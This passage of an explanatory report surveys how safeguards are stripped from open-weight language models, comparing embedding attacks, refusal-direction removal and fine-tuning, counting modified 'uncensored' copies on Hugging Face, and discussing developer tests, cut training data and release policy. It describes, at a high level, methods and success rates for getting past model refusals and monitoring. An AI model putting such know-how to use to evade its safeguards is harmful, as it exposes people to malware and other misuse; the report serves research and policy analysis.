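Dubey and colleagues ran several of these methods on the same requests. Across the four models that refused many requests to begin with, the embedding attack drew harmful replies to an average of 79% of requests. Removing refusal directions succeeded on 94%, and disabling neurons linked to refusal on 92%. Much of the time those two methods take is preparation, after which they took about as long per request as random noise, which typically produced its first harmful reply within a minute.

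For someone with many requests, removing the model's refusals once takes less time than running an embedding attack on each request. If removing refusals took ten minutes and an embedding attack took 30 seconds per request, the two methods would take the same total time for 20 requests.

Universal vectors should be easy to share because twenty vectors of 4,096 numbers each take only about 164 kilobytes at 16 bits per number, while a model with 8 billion parameters takes about 16 gigabytes. But the vectors work only on the model they were made for, and most chat programs accept text, not vectors, whereas a modified model runs in the same programs as the original.

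The effect of each method on the model's general ability is less clear. Fine-tuning worked very well in Hossain and colleagues' tests, without a large loss of general knowledge, and removing one direction should also do little harm. Vectors can do more damage, as the recitation experiments showed, but their effect ends when the attacker stops using them.

### Modified copies online

For *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), the research firm 10a Labs searched the model-sharing site Hugging Face for repositories created between January 2024 and early March 2026. It found 12,360 linked to the removal of safeguards. Of these, 3,471 held original modified models, 8,164 held compressed copies, and the rest held merged models or training data. The methods it describes are removing refusal directions, fine-tuning, and merging with other models. Embedding attacks aren't among them, as one would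 expect, since they don't produce a new model to upload.

Compressed copies store each weight in fewer bits. At 4 bits per weight, a model with 8 billion parameters shrinks from about 16 gigabytes to 4, small enough for an ordinary laptop. Models with 3 to 8 billion parameters made up 41% of all entries.

Until late 2025, removing refusals from a model required some knowledge of its internals. A free tool then reduced the job to a single command. The number of original modified models released each month rose from about 89 before the tool came out to about 338 afterwards, and more than half of the new ones were made with it. Some of this growth might have happened anyway, because developers were also releasing more open models to modify.

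Removing an original model does little to reduce supply, because other accounts have usually copied it. Three accounts had made 52% of the compressed copies. One of those accounts, with 936 copies, has since disappeared from Hugging Face, but 10a Labs reports that copies of its models persist elsewhere.

Other counts differ because researchers define a modified model differently. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025) found 11,598 "uncensored" models among more than 700,000 on Hugging Face. They averaged 15,461 downloads each, or about 179 million in total, but roughly 20 million of those were of Mistral-7B-v0.1, a base model that its developer never trained to refuse. Downloads also don't equal users, since one person or automated system can download the same model many times. Stokel-Walker (2026) reports in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* that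 more than 6,500 models had tags in July 2026 indicating that someone had removed their safeguards. This count misses modified models without such tags.

10a Labs also found 1,643 projects on the code-sharing site GitHub that use or recommend such models. It classed 25% as explicitly malicious, for example because their purpose was fraud or writing malware. The others could have legitimate uses. New projects began to multiply in mid-2025, as modified models became easier to install but before the one-command tool existed. Ease of use seems to have mattered more to this growth than the number of models available.

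These figures are approximate because a language model sorted the repositories, nobody checked a sample by hand, and the search covered only public pages on two sites. Still, people who want a model without refusals clearly have many to choose from.

### What embedding attacks add

If someone can download a copy of a model that has been modified not to refuse, attacking the original's embeddings gains them little. Such copies exist for most popular open-weight models. However, a 2025 survey by Sokhansanj, which 10a Labs cites, found that modified copies complied with only 74.1% of unsafe requests. An embedding attack might overcome some of the remaining refusals, but so might further fine-tuning.

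An attacker who wants help with hacking may not need to remove a model's safeguards. *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested the safeguards of an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. GLM-5.2 refused most requests that stated a malicious purpose, but it never refused when CAISI gave it ten tasks that involved building working exploits and stated no such purpose. Writing an exploit can be part of legitimate security testing, so it is hard to judge from the task alone whether a model should help.

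A model that fine-tuning can't make harmful might still give harmful answers in response to optimised embeddings. However, defences built to withstand fine-tuning have already failed against two simpler methods, prefilling and removing the refusal direction. Embedding attacks would give attackers a new option only if a defence stopped those methods too. The attacks are more useful to developers, who can run them before release to find out whether a defence has removed an ability or only made it harder to reach.

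Embedding attacks also help little against a model that never learned the dangerous material, because putting the missing facts in the prompt is easier than encoding them in vectors.

Fine-tuning can remain a practical alternative to embedding attacks on very large models, because attackers can train a small set of added weights. Fine-tuning all the weights takes far more memory than optimising a few embedding vectors. At 16 bits per weight, a model with 3 trillion parameters takes 6 terabytes before any training begins. Only one person has to fine-tune the model before everyone else can download the result. Moonshot, a Chinese developer, promised the weights of its 3-trillion-parameter Kimi K3.1 Pro by November 4, 2026. By November 11, according to Stokel-Walker, someone was advertising an "unrestricted" version on Hugging Face.

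Embedding attacks are most useful to an attacker who can send vectors to someone else's server but can't change the model's weights. An attacker who only wanted harmful text could run the same open-weight model on their own or a rented machine. The server is worth attacking if it offers something more, such as private documents or permission to send emails and run programs. The attacker may then want the model to issue one exact command, so the recitation experiments are directly relevant. A command is usually much shorter than the texts that researchers have made models recite with a single vector. Few systems are likely to be exposed, because the operator has to enable vector inputs and accept them from untrusted users.

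### Tests and restrictions before release

Developers of open-weight models increasingly plan for users who will remove the safeguards. Before releasing gpt-oss in 2025, OpenAI fine-tuned the larger model to be as capable as possible at dangerous tasks in biology and hacking. The fine-tuned model stayed below the company's threshold for "high" capability in both areas. Existing open models nearly matched it on most of the biology tests, so OpenAI concluded that the release wouldn't add much to what people could already do.

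This approach doesn't require predicting which attack will break the refusals, because the tester assumes that one will. Its weakness is that the result depends on the tools and data available at the time of the test. The weights stay available for years, and someone may later find a better way to train the model.

Z.ai trained GLM-5.3, a model with 320 billion parameters, specifically to find software vulnerabilities. At first, Z.ai let only selected security partners use the model, in controlled environments, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai published the weights after two weeks of safety evaluation with those partners.

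Baptista and Chen reported in August 2026 that Z.ai had also trained the model to reject malicious tasks and added systems to screen requests and monitor its work. Only the training is in the weights, so someone who downloads the model can leave out the screening and monitoring. They can also remove the trained refusals. Stokel-Walker reports that in September, Anthropic tested a version of GLM-5.3 without its refusals, and it complied with every harmful request in the test.

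Moonshot tried to limit the ability itself. It removed material related to cyberattacks from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro, as reported by Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*. On Moonshot's own test of exploiting real software flaws, the results were:

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the previous model | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |
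| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the cuts | 90.5% |

The cuts doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%, but the released model kept 83% of the improvement over Kimi K3. Moonshot said it aimed to avoid extending what freely available models can do, and the released version scores below DeepSeek's. The cuts worked by this standard, although the released model is still very good at hacking.

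The cuts may have had a limited effect partly because they came late. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as Kimi K3 with much more training on top, and removing material from the added training can't remove what Kimi K3 had already learned. General programming practice also helps a model find and exploit flaws, and a developer can't filter it out without losing much of what customers want. By contrast, filtering biology material in O'Brien and colleagues' experiments had no noticeable effect on general ability. Someone with suitable data could also try to recover the lost points by fine-tuning.

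Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) found similar results when it tested the released model on cyber ranges, simulated networks in which models attempt long, multi-step attacks. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that Kimi was the first open-weight model to match Anthropic's closed model from June on three new ranges. Neither model completed the hardest range.

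Official evaluations sometimes leave a model's safeguards in place. CAISI tested GLM-5.2 with its trained refusals intact and describes the results on safeguards as a lower bound, because users can remove refusals from the weights. Keeping the refusals probably had little effect on the measured hacking ability, since the model didn't refuse the exploit tasks. It matters more in biology, where GLM-5.2 refused some sensitive questions that a modified copy might answer.

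CAISI and AISI also tested Kimi K3 together. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that the model's safeguards did not block exploit development or offensive operations.

### Rules and the dispute over open release

Almost no open-weight model can keep its refusals when attacked, which is a problem for rules that target refusals. *Guardrails Under Test*, an article from CTC at West Point, a US counterterrorism research centre, calls for developers to test how well a model resists removal of its refusals before they release it. The results would be useful information, but requiring models to pass such a test would stop nearly every release, given that Hossain and colleagues found at least one successful attack on each of their 21 models. A condition based on what the model can do after someone removes its refusals, as in OpenAI's test, would let weaker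 models through and focus on the dangerous ones.

The article also proposes obligations for companies that run models for others. These could affect people who lack the hardware to run a large model themselves, but not those who run one privately. The article notes that an executive order of June 2, 2026 gave US agencies until August 1 to adopt a voluntary scheme for developers.

According to Stokel-Walker, the hosting site Hugging Face prohibits models designed to gain unauthorised access or generate malicious code. In early October it took down a version of GLM-5.3 marketed for offensive hacking, but similar models remained in November. Removing a model's refusals doesn't alone break the rule, because the modified model may have other uses. Since a few accounts make most of the compressed copies, stricter rules for those accounts would probably reduce supply more than pursuing the over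 a thousand people who make the originals. 10a Labs points out that such rules would also affect commercial services that rely on the same copies.

Supporters of open release point to uses that require a model's weights. AISI lists private hosting, adapting a model to a particular task, open collaboration and several kinds of safety research. Research on embedding attacks is an example of such safety research, since outside researchers could compute the gradients only because developers had published the weights. Being able to download the protected models likewise allowed Leo Schwinn and Simon Geisler to show that circuit breakers were weaker than reported.

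Baptista and Chen report that Z.ai also said advanced cyber-defence tools should be available to smaller security teams and open-source developers, not only to customers chosen by a few companies. Refusals can hinder this work, because testing a system's security often involves attacking it. The developer of the one-command tool told Stokel-Walker that removing refusals merely "turns a model into an answering machine".

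Critics reply that a developer can't recall a model or repair its safeguards once people have downloaded it. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, responded to GLM-5.3 by warning about open-weight models with hacking skills at or near the state of the art. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, accepts that determined criminals could remove safeguards themselves but distinguishes this from offering modified models to everyone. The growth in malicious projects that use easily installed models supports his distinction.

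Andrew Arditi, whose 2024 paper with colleagues identified the refusal direction, told Stokel-Walker that he feels "a bit torn" about whether such models should be available.

Much of the disagreement is about timing. In July 2026, AISI estimated that open-weight models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones in hacking, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025. Defenders with early access to a closed model can use that time to find and fix flaws before attackers get a comparable open one. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, argues that restrictions on closed models can no longer keep hacking abilities away from malicious users. If the gap is still several months, that claim is too strong, because even a temporary delay can be valuable. But two weeks of testing with selected partners, as with GLM-5.3, gives everyone else little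 time to prepare.

### More capable models, more harmful answers

If attacks already succeed nearly every time, bigger models can't become much easier to attack. They can still become more dangerous, because the risk from each request depends on two things:

chance of harm = chance that the model complies × chance that its answer works

Suppose an attack gets past the refusals of each of two models 80% of the time. If the weaker model's exploits work 2% of the time and the stronger model's work 12% of the time, an attacker gets a working exploit from 1.6% of requests to the weaker model and 9.6% of requests to the stronger one. The risk is six times as high with the stronger model, even though the attack success rate is the same.

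In Anthropic's tests, GLM-5.3 developed exploits for known browser vulnerabilities in 12% of attempts, according to Stokel-Walker. If attempts were independent, six of them would produce at least one exploit 54% of the time. Real attempts on the same flaw probably aren't independent, and a known flaw is useful only against people who haven't installed the fix. But a program can make hundreds of attempts, so even a low success rate can be enough to produce an exploit.

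Newer open models are improving quickly on such tasks. On ExploitBench, which measures how far a model gets towards fully exploiting a real flaw, GLM-5.2 scored 21.4% in CAISI's tests. Kimi K3 reached 32% in a later CAISI evaluation.

Size limits who can run the most capable models. Even at 4 bits per weight, a model with 3 trillion parameters takes 1.5 terabytes of memory, far more than a home computer has. This should exclude many casual users, but not a well-funded group or anyone who can rent the hardware. Companies can also run modified models for paying customers. 10a Labs describes one company that sells access to a modified model for $0.20 per million input tokens, although the models 10a Labs identified there are much smaller than Kimi K3.1 Pro.

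A model can also become more dangerous without getting larger. Kimi K3.1 Pro is a further-trained version of Kimi K3, so its vectors should be as wide. An attacker should therefore have the same control over both models under Fort's formula, unless the extra training changed χ. Yet the share of exploitation tasks the model could solve rose from 33.3% to 81%.
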